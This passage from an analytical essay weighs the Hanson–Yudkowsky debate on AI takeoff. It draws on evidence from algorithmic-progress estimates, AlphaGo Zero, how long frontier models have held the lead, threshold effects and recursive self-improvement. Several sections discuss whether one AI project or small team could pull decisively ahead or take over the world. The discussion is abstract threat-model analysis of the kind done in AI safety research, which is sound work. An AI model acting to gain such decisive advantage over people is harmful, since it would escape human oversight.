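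Independent evidence does support a large gain, though. Sanderson and colleagues used the translation results in the original Transformer paper. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and matched or beat an earlier system that took 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of more than 20x. A second comparison, of 2.3 × 10^19 with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, suggests a gain of about 50x. Both figures probably overstate the gain from the architecture, because the older system in each comparison was an ensemble, which combines several separately trained models and so takes several times as much compute to train as a single model. But all of these systems were full-sized for their time, so the comparisons needed no extrapolation.

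The evidence for scale dependence is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Transformers also improved faster than LSTMs at modeling speech, but they cite others that found little difference in exponents between architectures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates the case in saying that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that algorithmic progress has favored large scales, because their experiments make this likely for only one pair of architectures.

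### Why a smooth trend can hide one large advance

The 22,000x estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, rather than controlled experiments, to compare each model's performance with its size and the amount of text it was trained on. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

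Such a steady rate sounds like the result of many small improvements, but the method assumes steadiness from the start. Ho and colleagues treat a model with N parameters in year Y as if it had this many:

N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ is a constant rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate from the data. Because the rate is constant, the formula can't represent a sudden advance. If efficiency had jumped in 2017 and hardly changed in other years, the fit would spread the jump over the whole period. They also tried versions in which the scaling exponents could differ or change over time. These fitted almost as well, so we can't tell from the data which version is right.

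Gundlach and colleagues show how a single invention can produce a smooth trend. If developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year without any new invention, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x. A smooth rise in measured efficiency is therefore poor evidence for Hanson's view that progress consists of many small steps.

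Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises another objection. Ho and colleagues assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year, but some have better ones, and this may affect how much data and compute they choose to use. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the method attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because they don't need it, the method overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, the method estimated a true rate of 45% a year as 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in a case of the second.

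Whitfill also found a hint that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. They estimated an exponent of about 0.04 for the effect of more data, but in controlled experiments it is about 0.37. They divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of progress, so their rate could be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two exponents may differ for other reasons.

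The full correction seems too large. At a ninth of the rate, 22,000x would shrink to about 3x over the whole period, which is less than the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM even in the smallest comparison by Gundlach and colleagues. The objection still weakens any conclusion that relies on the total of 22,000x, including the claim that something must explain the 6.5x gap between that figure and 3,360x. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm, which is close to what Hanson suggested.

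Later estimates haven't settled the matter. The ones Epoch AI collected have error ranges running from 1.1x to 300x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that there was too little data to test whether progress depends on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that even the estimates that agree, at around 3x or 4x a year, measure different things, because some concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running it.

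### Other claims on the credit

Two later findings would reduce the Transformer's share. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models with a fixed gain of 2x, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute. One of them puts the gain at 7x at 10^22 FLOP. Using 7x instead of 2x lowers the Transformer's share of the logarithmic gain from 72% to 63%.

The other finding, from Patel and Han, is that better training data gained 12.0x between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs gained 3.7x. They trained models on different combinations of public model designs and public text collections, one of each from every year in that period, using up to 10^19 FLOP. All the designs were Transformers, starting with OpenAI's GPT-2, so the comparison doesn't cover the switch from LSTMs. But it is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that later design changes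 added little efficiency in small models.

If we add the 12.0x for data to the decomposition, the Transformer's share falls to about half. This is a rough estimate, because Patel and Han measured performance with multiple-choice tests rather than loss. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Still, the gains from data came from several teams that each improved on earlier ways of collecting and filtering web pages. That pattern is closer to Hanson's picture of innovation than the Transformer is.

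All of these figures concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example to reason through a problem before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute, although they cost more to run. Forethought thinks the training method behind them probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of recent years. It also suspects that the method barely works in small models, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain from the Transformer changes with compute, but nobody has done the same for this method.

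## What have individual AI breakthroughs shown about the size of advances?

People on both sides of this debate have argued from famous results more often than from controlled experiments like those with the Transformer. Of these results, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in October 2017. Hanson was too quick to dismiss it as evidence, but it is better evidence of how good a program can become at one game than of how far one team can get ahead in AI as a whole. No language model has led the others for more than a few months since early 2024.

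### Learning Go without human games

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis 2017) describes what DeepMind removed from its earlier Go programs. Those programs started by learning from thousands of games between people. They used some hand-designed features of the board, one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and fast random games to check those estimates. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, took only the positions of the stones as input, used a single network for both jobs, and played no random games.

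At first the network played random moves against itself. A search procedure used the network to look ahead and choose moves, and training then adjusted the network to predict those moves and the game's winner. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 40 days, it won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, the version that had defeated the world number one, Ke Jie.

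The second score gives a better idea of how large the advance was. DeepMind rated its programs on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. Crazy Stone, a leading program before AlphaGo, had about 1,900 points. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 had about 3,140, the one that beat Lee had 3,740, and Master had 4,860. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,190, only about 330 points more than Master, while Master had improved on its predecessor by more than 1,100.

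### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero's success favored his side of the debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to be arguing that the knowledge people had accumulated over centuries would prevent rapid gains in AI. AlphaGo Zero played better without using any human knowledge of Go.

Yudkowsky also thought Hanson's view ruled out a single laboratory pulling far ahead, because in that view each use of AI would need many components from many specialized companies, but AlphaGo Zero needed very few. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any program improving its own design. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have bet against such fast progress and lost.

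He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that Go is unusually easy to practice because a program can play against itself. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple tool that far outperforms people at one kind of task, such as sorting lists. Computer scientists have long had such tools, and he had never claimed that all of them had already been found, only that they would not be enough for an AI that could do most of the work in the economy.

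DeepMind had a large lead in Go, but that did not make it better than everyone else at writing software or designing drugs. This is a good argument against the claim about one laboratory pulling ahead.

Hanson also replied that one large event, such as an earthquake, should barely change our estimate of a distribution, but two in a row would change it more. On Overcoming Bias, he gave the September 11 attacks as another example.

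### How much one event should change an estimate

We can test this with a simple model. Suppose a field has made 1,000 advances, and their sizes follow a power law with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of a. The chance that at least one of them is larger than 100 is:

P = 1 − (1 − 100^(−a))^1000

An advance that large has about a 10% chance of occurring if the exponent a is 2 and about a 98% chance if a is 1.2, so it is about ten times as likely in the lumpier field. Someone who started with a 20% probability that the exponent was 1.2 and an 80% probability that it was 2 should raise the probability of 1.2 to about 72% after learning that the field had made such an advance.

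The result depends heavily on what exactly we have learned:

| What we learn | Chance if a = 2 | Chance if a = 1.2 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one advance in 1,000 is above 100 | 9.5% | 98% | 10 |
| At least two are above 100 | 0.5% | 91% | about 190 |
| At least one is above 20 | 92% | nearly 100% | 1.1 |
| At least one of 10 such fields has an advance above 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |
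| At least one of 50 such fields has an advance above 100 | 99% | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

Hanson is right that two large advances count for much more than one, but the ratio of 190 assumes that the two are independent. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero came from the same team and shared much of their design, so the second was far more likely once the first had succeeded. AlphaZero, which used the same method to beat leading chess and shogi programs in December 2017, was also hardly a separate draw from the distribution, though it showed that the method worked for other board games.

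The last two rows show what happens if someone picks an example because it is extreme. If Yudkowsky would have cited a breakthrough in any of 50 areas of AI, we should expect him to find one even if large advances are rare. Counting how many areas had a breakthrough would be fairer. In this model, about one area in ten would have one if the exponent is 2, and nearly all would if it is 1.2.

Yudkowsky can partly answer this objection. When the first AlphaGo appeared in January 2016, he wrote that he had already named a sudden improvement in Go by a neural network as a warning sign. If so, he did not pick Go after the fact. But he had named it in private conversation, so others cannot easily check the prediction.

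Hanson's reply is strongest when we already know the sizes of many earlier advances. For a power law with a minimum of 1, the standard estimate of the exponent is the number of advances divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their sizes. If 1,000 known advances give an estimate of 2, the logarithms add up to 500. One more advance of size 100 adds 4.6 to that sum and lowers the estimate from 2.00 to 1.98.

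This calculation assumes that a single curve describes both ordinary and extreme advances. That is risky, since Golosovsky and Solomon found more physics papers with over 1,000 citations than a curve fitted to the rest would predict. If AI advances are similar, we can learn little about the largest from a thousand small ones, and most of our evidence about the largest comes from the few extreme events. In any case, nobody has a list of a thousand AI advances with their sizes.

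The comparison with earthquakes also supports Hanson's argument less than it seems to. Seismologists have records of many big earthquakes, so they aren't surprised by another one, but they also expect more. Likewise, if AlphaGo Zero should not change our estimate because history already contains many advances of that size, we should already expect another. September 11 is an even worse comparison, because those attacks killed far more people than any earlier terrorist attack. Anyone who had thought an attack on that scale was practically impossible should have changed their estimate.

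### How large was the jump in Go?

The table also shows that AlphaGo is fairly strong evidence that its field is lumpy if it was 100 times as large as the field's smallest advances, but almost no evidence if it was only 20 times as large. Both kinds of field would probably have produced an advance of the smaller size.

In January 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. Two months later, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that much of this apparent jump came from hardware, data and effort. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than had been reported for any earlier Go program. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on it, while one or two people at Facebook had built a rival that was improving quickly.

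Brundage used DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware to separate the effect of hardware from that of software. The smallest version, with 48 processors and one graphics processor, was rated around 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone on fairly similar hardware. This comparison reduces AlphaGo's lead from about 1,200 points to about 300.

Throughout the historical record of Go programs, playing strength partly reflects how much computing power people chose to use. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores. Less than a year later, AlphaGo played Fan Hui using 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors.

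Brundage adds that AlphaGo arrived close to the date given by the one careful forecast he cites. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was about one year too early. Progress then slowed, so a forecast made in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of schedule, judging by the reported performance of earlier programs.

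Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also thought the jump in Go was smaller than Yudkowsky believed. In a conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, he asked whether Yudkowsky had a prediction for how a graph of chess engines' strength over time would look, and whether neural networks would be a noticeable jump in it. Chess is a useful comparison because programmers had worked on it much longer and harder than on Go. If the same method made a large difference in Go and a small one in chess, part of the jump in Go happened because Go had been neglected.

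Subtracting the effect of hardware could understate AlphaGo's advance, though. Nobody knows how well Crazy Stone would have played with 280 graphics processors. If older programs could not have made good use of them, AlphaGo's ability to do so was part of the advance. Similarly, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM looks modest at small scale, but it would be a mistake to attribute the rest of its advantage to hardware alone.

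The hardware argument is also much weaker for the later versions of AlphaGo. *Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin 2017) points out that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware produced only roughly linear growth in its Elo rating, so faster progress would require better algorithms. Master was rated more than 1,100 points higher than the version that beat Lee, but ran on 4 of Google's specialized chips instead of 48. Silver and Hassabis attribute AlphaGo's growing efficiency at first to better hardware and more recently to better algorithms.

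But playing took much less computation than training. By one estimate, AlphaGo Zero's training took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twenty times the typical figure for a notable AI model in 2023. A small team with the same idea but without such resources could not have used it. Yudkowsky himself suggested that other groups could not build AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. The idea spread quickly, however. Within about a week of the announcement, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto had released Leela Zero, an open-source program based on DeepMind's published method, although it still had to be trained.

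### Image recognition

In 2019, a reader asked Hanson whether progress in image recognition was evidence of lumpiness. Error rates on ImageNet, a standard test, had fallen by more than ten percentage points in four years, mainly because researchers had scaled up one type of neural network. Hanson answered that this progress looked much less unusual when compared with the growth in hardware and other resources. He added that some parts of any field always progress faster than others, so the question is whether the fast-moving part is unusually large.

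The biggest single step was AlexNet, which mislabeled 16.4% of the images in the 2012 competition, when every other team that year and in the two previous years had mislabeled at least 25%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this was not a jump of more than ten years' progress at the earlier rate, but ten years is a demanding threshold. If the best error rate had been falling by two points a year, AlexNet would still have made more than four years' progress at once. The earlier rate is also uncertain, because AI Impacts estimated it from only two years of competition data.

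Hanson asked how large the fast-moving area of AI is, and that question has become harder for him to answer. In 2012, one could describe image recognition as a small part of AI that happened to be doing well. Neural networks have since transformed translation, speech recognition, board games and text generation, which together make up a large part of AI, though this took several further advances over more than a decade.

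### Scoring the debate of 2008

We can now use language models to check some of the predictions from Hanson and Yudkowsky's original debate. Hanson's clearest mistake was about Cyc, a database of facts about the world that Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered by hand. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, while Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the real world. By 2011, Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind. Language models now learn far more from ordinary text, and their developers don't need Cyc.

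But Hanson liked Cyc because he thought AI systems learned slowly mainly for lack of knowledge, and he was closer to the truth about that. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing. AlphaGo Zero could do without human knowledge because the rules of Go determine who wins, so it could generate as many useful games as it needed. Most subjects have no such rules. Even DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II started by learning from human games.

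Hanson's view of computing power has also held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky estimated that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson thought that AI mostly succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously, which fairly describes much of the progress since 2012. Yudkowsky could still be right that a much more efficient method exists, but researchers have not found it.

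Another disagreement is more relevant to whether one team can pull ahead. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to differ so much in design that an improvement to one would be hard to transfer to another. Hanson expected designs to converge as the technology matured, as they had in other industries, which would let improvements spread. Designs did converge, and many competing laboratories now use Transformers for text, images and speech.

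In 2023, one reader went through the 700-page debate and scored predictions like these. He found that Hanson had done slightly better, and thought that weighting the topics differently could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. Other readers judged the same predictions and thought Yudkowsky had done better. Both debaters were often vague about what they expected, so much of the score depends on how generously we read them.

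The disagreement about the number of insights is the hardest to judge. Yudkowsky guessed that human-level AI was about ten insights away, and that it might take only one or two important ones. Hanson expected many small ones. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 because of many small improvements, which sounds like Hanson's view. Critics replied that the main insight behind the Transformer was very simple, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mostly because OpenAI had used much more compute and done the engineering this required.

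These accounts conflict less than they seem to. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are both Transformers, so Altman was describing progress made after the Transformer, the large advance that accounted for most of the measured gain in training efficiency. If the critics are right that compute made most of the difference after that, then the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came more from OpenAI's willingness to spend more money than from insights, large or small.

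### Has anyone pulled ahead?

We can also check directly whether one developer has got far ahead of the others. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of language models into one score. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026, when Epoch made its count. The median model led for about seven weeks. Some leads were also very small. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so one point is less than a month of progress.

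These figures are for individual models, and a company can lead for longer. OpenAI, for example, stays ahead when one of its models replaces another at the top. Claude Fable 5 was the first Anthropic model to lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out two years earlier.

Developers outside the leading group are also fairly close behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. From January to May 2026, the open models were behind by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. This was slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. According to Epoch, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

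So far, Hanson has been right that no team would leave the others far behind. But the teams could stay close even if advances are large. The leading laboratories use similar methods and spend similar amounts, so an important discovery tends to raise all their scores. How often the lead changes also depends on when companies release their models. If three equally good laboratories each released a model every 21 weeks, with the releases evenly spaced, the lead would change every seven weeks whatever the size of the advances.

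The length of a lead is therefore a poor measure of the size of an advance. If rivals need three months to copy any discovery, a company will lead for about three months whether its discovery is worth three months of ordinary progress or three years. The size of its lead would be a better measure. A discovery worth three years would put a model about 45 points ahead, which is more than the index rose between early 2024 and mid-2026. No model that outsiders can test has led by anything close to that, though a laboratory could have a better one that it has not released.

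The two longest leads also suggest that a larger advance doesn't necessarily produce a longer lead. OpenAI's o1 introduced training for step-by-step reasoning, which Forethought considers the biggest single leap of recent years, but another model passed o1 within about three months. GPT-4 led for a year, although Altman attributed its gains to many small improvements. Its lead may have come more from OpenAI investing earlier than its competitors than from any one discovery.

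Yudkowsky could answer that none of this tests his main prediction. He expected one project to pull far ahead once an AI became good at improving itself, and he thought AlphaGo Zero had shown surprisingly fast gains even before that point. Close competition between systems that people still largely design is better evidence about how quickly discoveries spread between companies today than about a system that could make many discoveries before anyone had time to copy the first.

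## Can many small contributions produce a sudden jump in capability?

Many small contributions can produce a sudden jump if they achieve little until the last one is in place. So Hanson could be right that most advances are small and still be wrong to expect AI to improve gradually. Citations and patents can't settle this, because at best they measure how large advances are, not how they combine.

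### Adding, multiplying and completing a set

Suppose researchers make 20 equally difficult contributions to a system, one every six months. If the effects add up, each contribution supplies 5% of the final capability. If they multiply and each makes the system 10% better, the system ends up 6.7 times as good as at the start. The last contribution then adds six times as much as the first in absolute terms, but it is still a 10% improvement. Progress is fairly smooth in both cases.

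Now suppose the system does nothing useful until all 20 contributions are in place. The first 19 have no visible effect, and the 20th makes the system fully work, even though it was no harder to find than the others. A commenter on Hanson's 2018 post gave the first nuclear bomb as an example. Many small improvements each added nothing to the maximum yield of a nuclear device, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT.

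Many tasks fall between these extremes. If a task has n steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and mistakes are independent, a system that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability pⁿ:

| Reliability per step | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

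When a system's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99%, it looks only slightly better on tests of single steps, but it goes from nearly always failing a 20-step task to usually completing it.

But this change need not be sudden in time. If the error rate per step halves every year, success on the 20-step task takes about 4.4 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The 100-step task also takes about 4.4 years, starting a little over two years later. In this model, longer tasks delay the rise without making it steeper. The economy also contains tasks of many lengths, so their total value rises more smoothly than success on any one of them, which further supports Hanson's view. A jump would require reliability to improve quickly, for example because researchers found a way for the system to notice and correct most of its own mistakes.

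Issa Rice's wiki entry *Missing gear for intelligence* describes the stricter case, in which one more part completes a set. It distinguishes this from the idea that intelligence has a "secret sauce", meaning a large conceptual breakthrough. The missing gear can be small, and it may not be a separate part, since an AI might just cross a line at which it becomes useful. Rice imagines an AI that is no help with AI research at an IQ of 30 but can automate some of the work at 35. The first project to reach 35 might outgrow the others.

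If the last part is small, though, rivals who already have the other parts can probably find it soon. Completing a set can therefore produce a large jump in capability but only a short lead. In the example with 20 contributions, a rival that has the first 19 would be about six months behind. To make that lead permanent, the first team would have to do something decisive with its working system before the others caught up.

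### Thresholds that people can see coming

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) gives an economic reason to expect thresholds to matter less than this. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 meters per second. Manufacturers whose guns shoot at 100 meters per second would try to reach 500 even if the new gun cost nearly a hundred times as much. Bullet speed might therefore jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts says that nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, because explosive power per unit of mass jumped without an obvious jump in cost-effectiveness.

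I don't expect this to protect us from an unnoticed threshold, because manufacturers can aim for 500 meters per second only if they know that the number matters. Rice raises the same doubt. Cost-effectiveness is also the wrong measure for a rival, since a country without nuclear weapons has to worry about what its enemy's bomb can do, however much the enemy paid for it. The argument works better against the idea of a small team taking over the world, because a known threshold that is expensive to cross favors whoever can spend the most.

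AI Impacts considers a related argument about uneven skills. A machine must be good enough at every part of a job to replace the person doing it. By the time its weakest skill is adequate, its other skills may be far better than a person's. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to be allowed on the road, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could then improve abruptly when these cars become common.

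Such a jump usually doesn't happen, because people can supply what the machine lacks. Drivers already use computers for navigation, so navigation won't suddenly improve when cars drive themselves. But as AI Impacts concedes, a human driver cannot use a computer's speed if the computer drives badly. We should expect more abrupt progress where people and machines cannot easily share the work.

### When complements spread out an advance

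Hanson replies to the threshold objection that a large insight needs many small complementary ones to work, which spreads its effect over time. Whether the effect is spread out depends on how useful the large insight is without the small ones.

Suppose an insight will eventually make a system 100 times better, but needs 20 complements, one of which arrives every six months. If each complement makes the system about 26% better, the gain is spread evenly over ten years, as Hanson expects. If the insight is useless until all 20 are in place, the whole 100-fold gain arrives at the end of the tenth year, so the complements delay the jump without making it smaller.

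A contribution can take effect faster if its complements already exist, perhaps because researchers developed them for other purposes. A new training method, for example, might run on chips that companies already own, use data they have already collected, and have most of its effect in the first few months. The Transformer benefited from both existing and later complements, since it was useful almost immediately and gained more as compute grew.

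A system may also be only as good as its weakest component. If ten components are all at about the same level, improving the weakest helps only until another becomes the weakest. If nine are at level 100 and one is at level 1, raising that one to 100 makes the system 100 times better. So Hanson's reply is strongest when developers keep the components in balance. They have a strong incentive to do so, because work on the weakest component improves the system most, but they have to know which one it is.

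### Human origins

Hanson's own account of human origins is one of the best examples his critics could use. He told AI Impacts that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that a person who had never benefited from culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. In his view, the ability to accumulate innovations through culture set humans apart.

Learning from one another required people to watch what others did, map it onto their own bodies, control their movements well enough to copy it, and make sounds distinct enough for language. Hanson thinks chimpanzees aren't quite good enough at these things, and that modest improvements took our ancestors past a threshold.

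He tells this story to show that human success did not depend on a great change in architecture, and it does show that if he is right about the biology. But it also means that a few modest improvements led to one of the largest changes in the history of life. Someone who had measured only the changes in the brain would have predicted only a slightly more intelligent ape.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the later debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the point with neuron counts, which roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase had fairly dull results, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

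Christiano, whom Alexander quotes, answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore take a long time to appear. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales rise sharply at once. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to overlook such an easy improvement.

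Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that this makes AI development different, but replied that human evolution is still evidence about what kinds of minds are possible. Brains selected for making handaxes and outwitting other humans could also design nuclear plants, so a small change to a design can sometimes produce many new abilities at once.

I think Christiano's answer weakens the analogy considerably. His argument works best for abilities that companies already know they want and can measure, but companies could still overlook an ability whose value nobody had recognized.

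In a passage quoted in *Missing gear for intelligence*, Yudkowsky points out a problem with applying the missing gear idea to evolution. Every ancestor had to function, so evolution could not build a machine around a gear that was not there yet. Engineers, however, can design the rest of a machine around a part they plan to add later, so in this respect a sudden jump from adding the last missing part is easier to imagine in AI than in evolution.

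The human case is also weaker evidence about leads than about jumps, because chimpanzees could not copy the abilities that let humans accumulate culture, while an AI company can hire a rival's engineers or read its papers. The transition was slow by our standards. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about seven million years ago, and intermediate species such as *Homo erectus* spread across much of the Old World. Alexander calculates that if the 500 million years since the Cambrian period are scaled to the history of AI since 1955, seven million years corresponds to about one year. He calls the comparison forced, and there is no good reason to think the two processes run at proportional speeds.

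### Advances that lead to more advances

Self-improvement raises a different problem, because a small advance might lead to a series of others, each helping to produce the next. Another commenter on Hanson's post predicted "some small lump that snowballs into the largest lump ever".

Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to k further improvements of the same size. If k is less than 1, one improvement eventually produces this many in total:

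1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9, and 100 if k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. An advance that raised k from 0.9 to 0.99 might seem minor at the time, but it would make the total from each later improvement ten times as large.

Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 produces very different results from 1.001. He is right about the eventual results, but the difference can take a long time to appear. After 100 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to 90% of its original rate, and the second has grown to 111%. The second needs 693 rounds to double. Neutrons complete a round in a tiny fraction of a second, but if a round of AI improvement took a week, the doubling would take more than thirteen years.

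Crossing k = 1 produces a sudden jump only if the rounds are very short or k rises well above 1. With k at 1.5, the rate more than doubles every two rounds. Most research gets harder as people make the easiest discoveries, which would lower k over time. But a more intelligent AI might make discoveries more easily, which would raise k. The model assumes that these effects cancel.

One reply in the comments on Hanson's post was that an advance that allows more self-improvement is a larger lump. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it changes the measure from an advance's direct effect to its total effect. The direct effect is how much the advance improves the system straight away. The total effect also includes everything the improved system goes on to discover. An advance that raises k from 0.9 to 0.99 could have a tiny direct effect and an enormous total effect.

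If the size of an advance means its total effect, including its later consequences, then any advance that started a takeoff would count as unusually large. Hanson's premise that a team gets far ahead only by finding an unusually large advance would then be true almost by definition, but nobody could tell how large an advance was when it was made. The compute-equivalent gains measured for language models are direct effects, so they can't rule out a large total effect. Citations and patent values include some later consequences, but they come from a history in which people did nearly all of the inventing.

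Hanson can still argue, as he did in 2008 with the example of Engelbart, that inventions which greatly speed up further invention have been rare. AI Impacts similarly argues that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. These arguments are a good reason to be skeptical of any particular feedback loop. But they are about how much advances speed up later ones, and we can't infer that from data showing that most advances are small.

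### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the missing part

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI progress will probably be continuous because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Someone would therefore build a slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already transform the world. He predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within a single year. Even that would be extremely fast. Alexander reports that Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance to a takeoff faster than this.

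Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that an AI with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the later system's ability, and that a system with 95% of the ability need not have 95% of the effect. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. Bitcoin shows that having most of the ideas can have very little effect. But he chose it because it succeeded suddenly, so it isn't evidence of how often such jumps happen.

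When the two discussed this directly that September, Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano expected this to happen all the time in individual projects, but not in the best ones, because the leading projects have already found the easy improvements.

When a lagging team adds a part it was missing, it usually just catches up with the leaders, who already have that part. To leap far ahead of everyone, a team must find a part that all the leaders have missed. Christiano thought this was plausible in neglected areas, and he explained AlphaGo's jump partly by the move from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He thought it much less likely in an industry that had spent enormous sums looking for improvements.

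They also disagreed about what a smooth trend can tell us. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Alexander also quotes a comment in which the writer Gwern made a similar point about real language models. Their scores on a standard text-prediction test improved steadily, but nobody could have predicted which score would make a model useful.

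Christiano answered that he would also predict gradual change in more practical measures, such as how much people pay for AI or the jobs it does. This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky, who did not offer a measure he thought would jump before a takeoff. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep powerful AI from showing up in economic statistics. That may be true, but it makes his view hard to test in advance.

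AI research is an example of how both could be partly right. Suppose AI does a share of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research becomes twice as fast when AI does 50% of the work, 10 times as fast at 90%, and 100 times as fast at 99%. Automating the last 1% removes the limit set by human speed altogether, so it matters far more than automating the first half. But if AI takes over the work gradually, there will be plenty of warning before that last step.

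Alexander suggests that Yudkowsky could argue that any AI that can do two-thirds of groundbreaking research can do all of it. Alexander doubts this, because in some laboratories interns probably do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor to solve a few problems.

Later that month, Christiano gave two general reasons to doubt that a small idea would have a huge effect: making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and more people work on a problem when the rewards are larger. Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but said Christiano also had to assume that several groups would invest heavily beforehand and that their investments would pay off without any really large thresholds. Hanson's evidence that innovation takes many small contributions supports the point they agreed on, but doesn't show that there are no large thresholds.

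## Does the record of past innovation apply to an AI insight not yet found?

The record Hanson uses contains only insights that people have already had. A critic can accept that nearly all of them were small and still expect the insight that makes AI generally intelligent to be enormous. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability. Hanson thinks a future AI insight belongs with other innovations, while Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't because he believes intelligence has a simple, general core that nobody has found yet.

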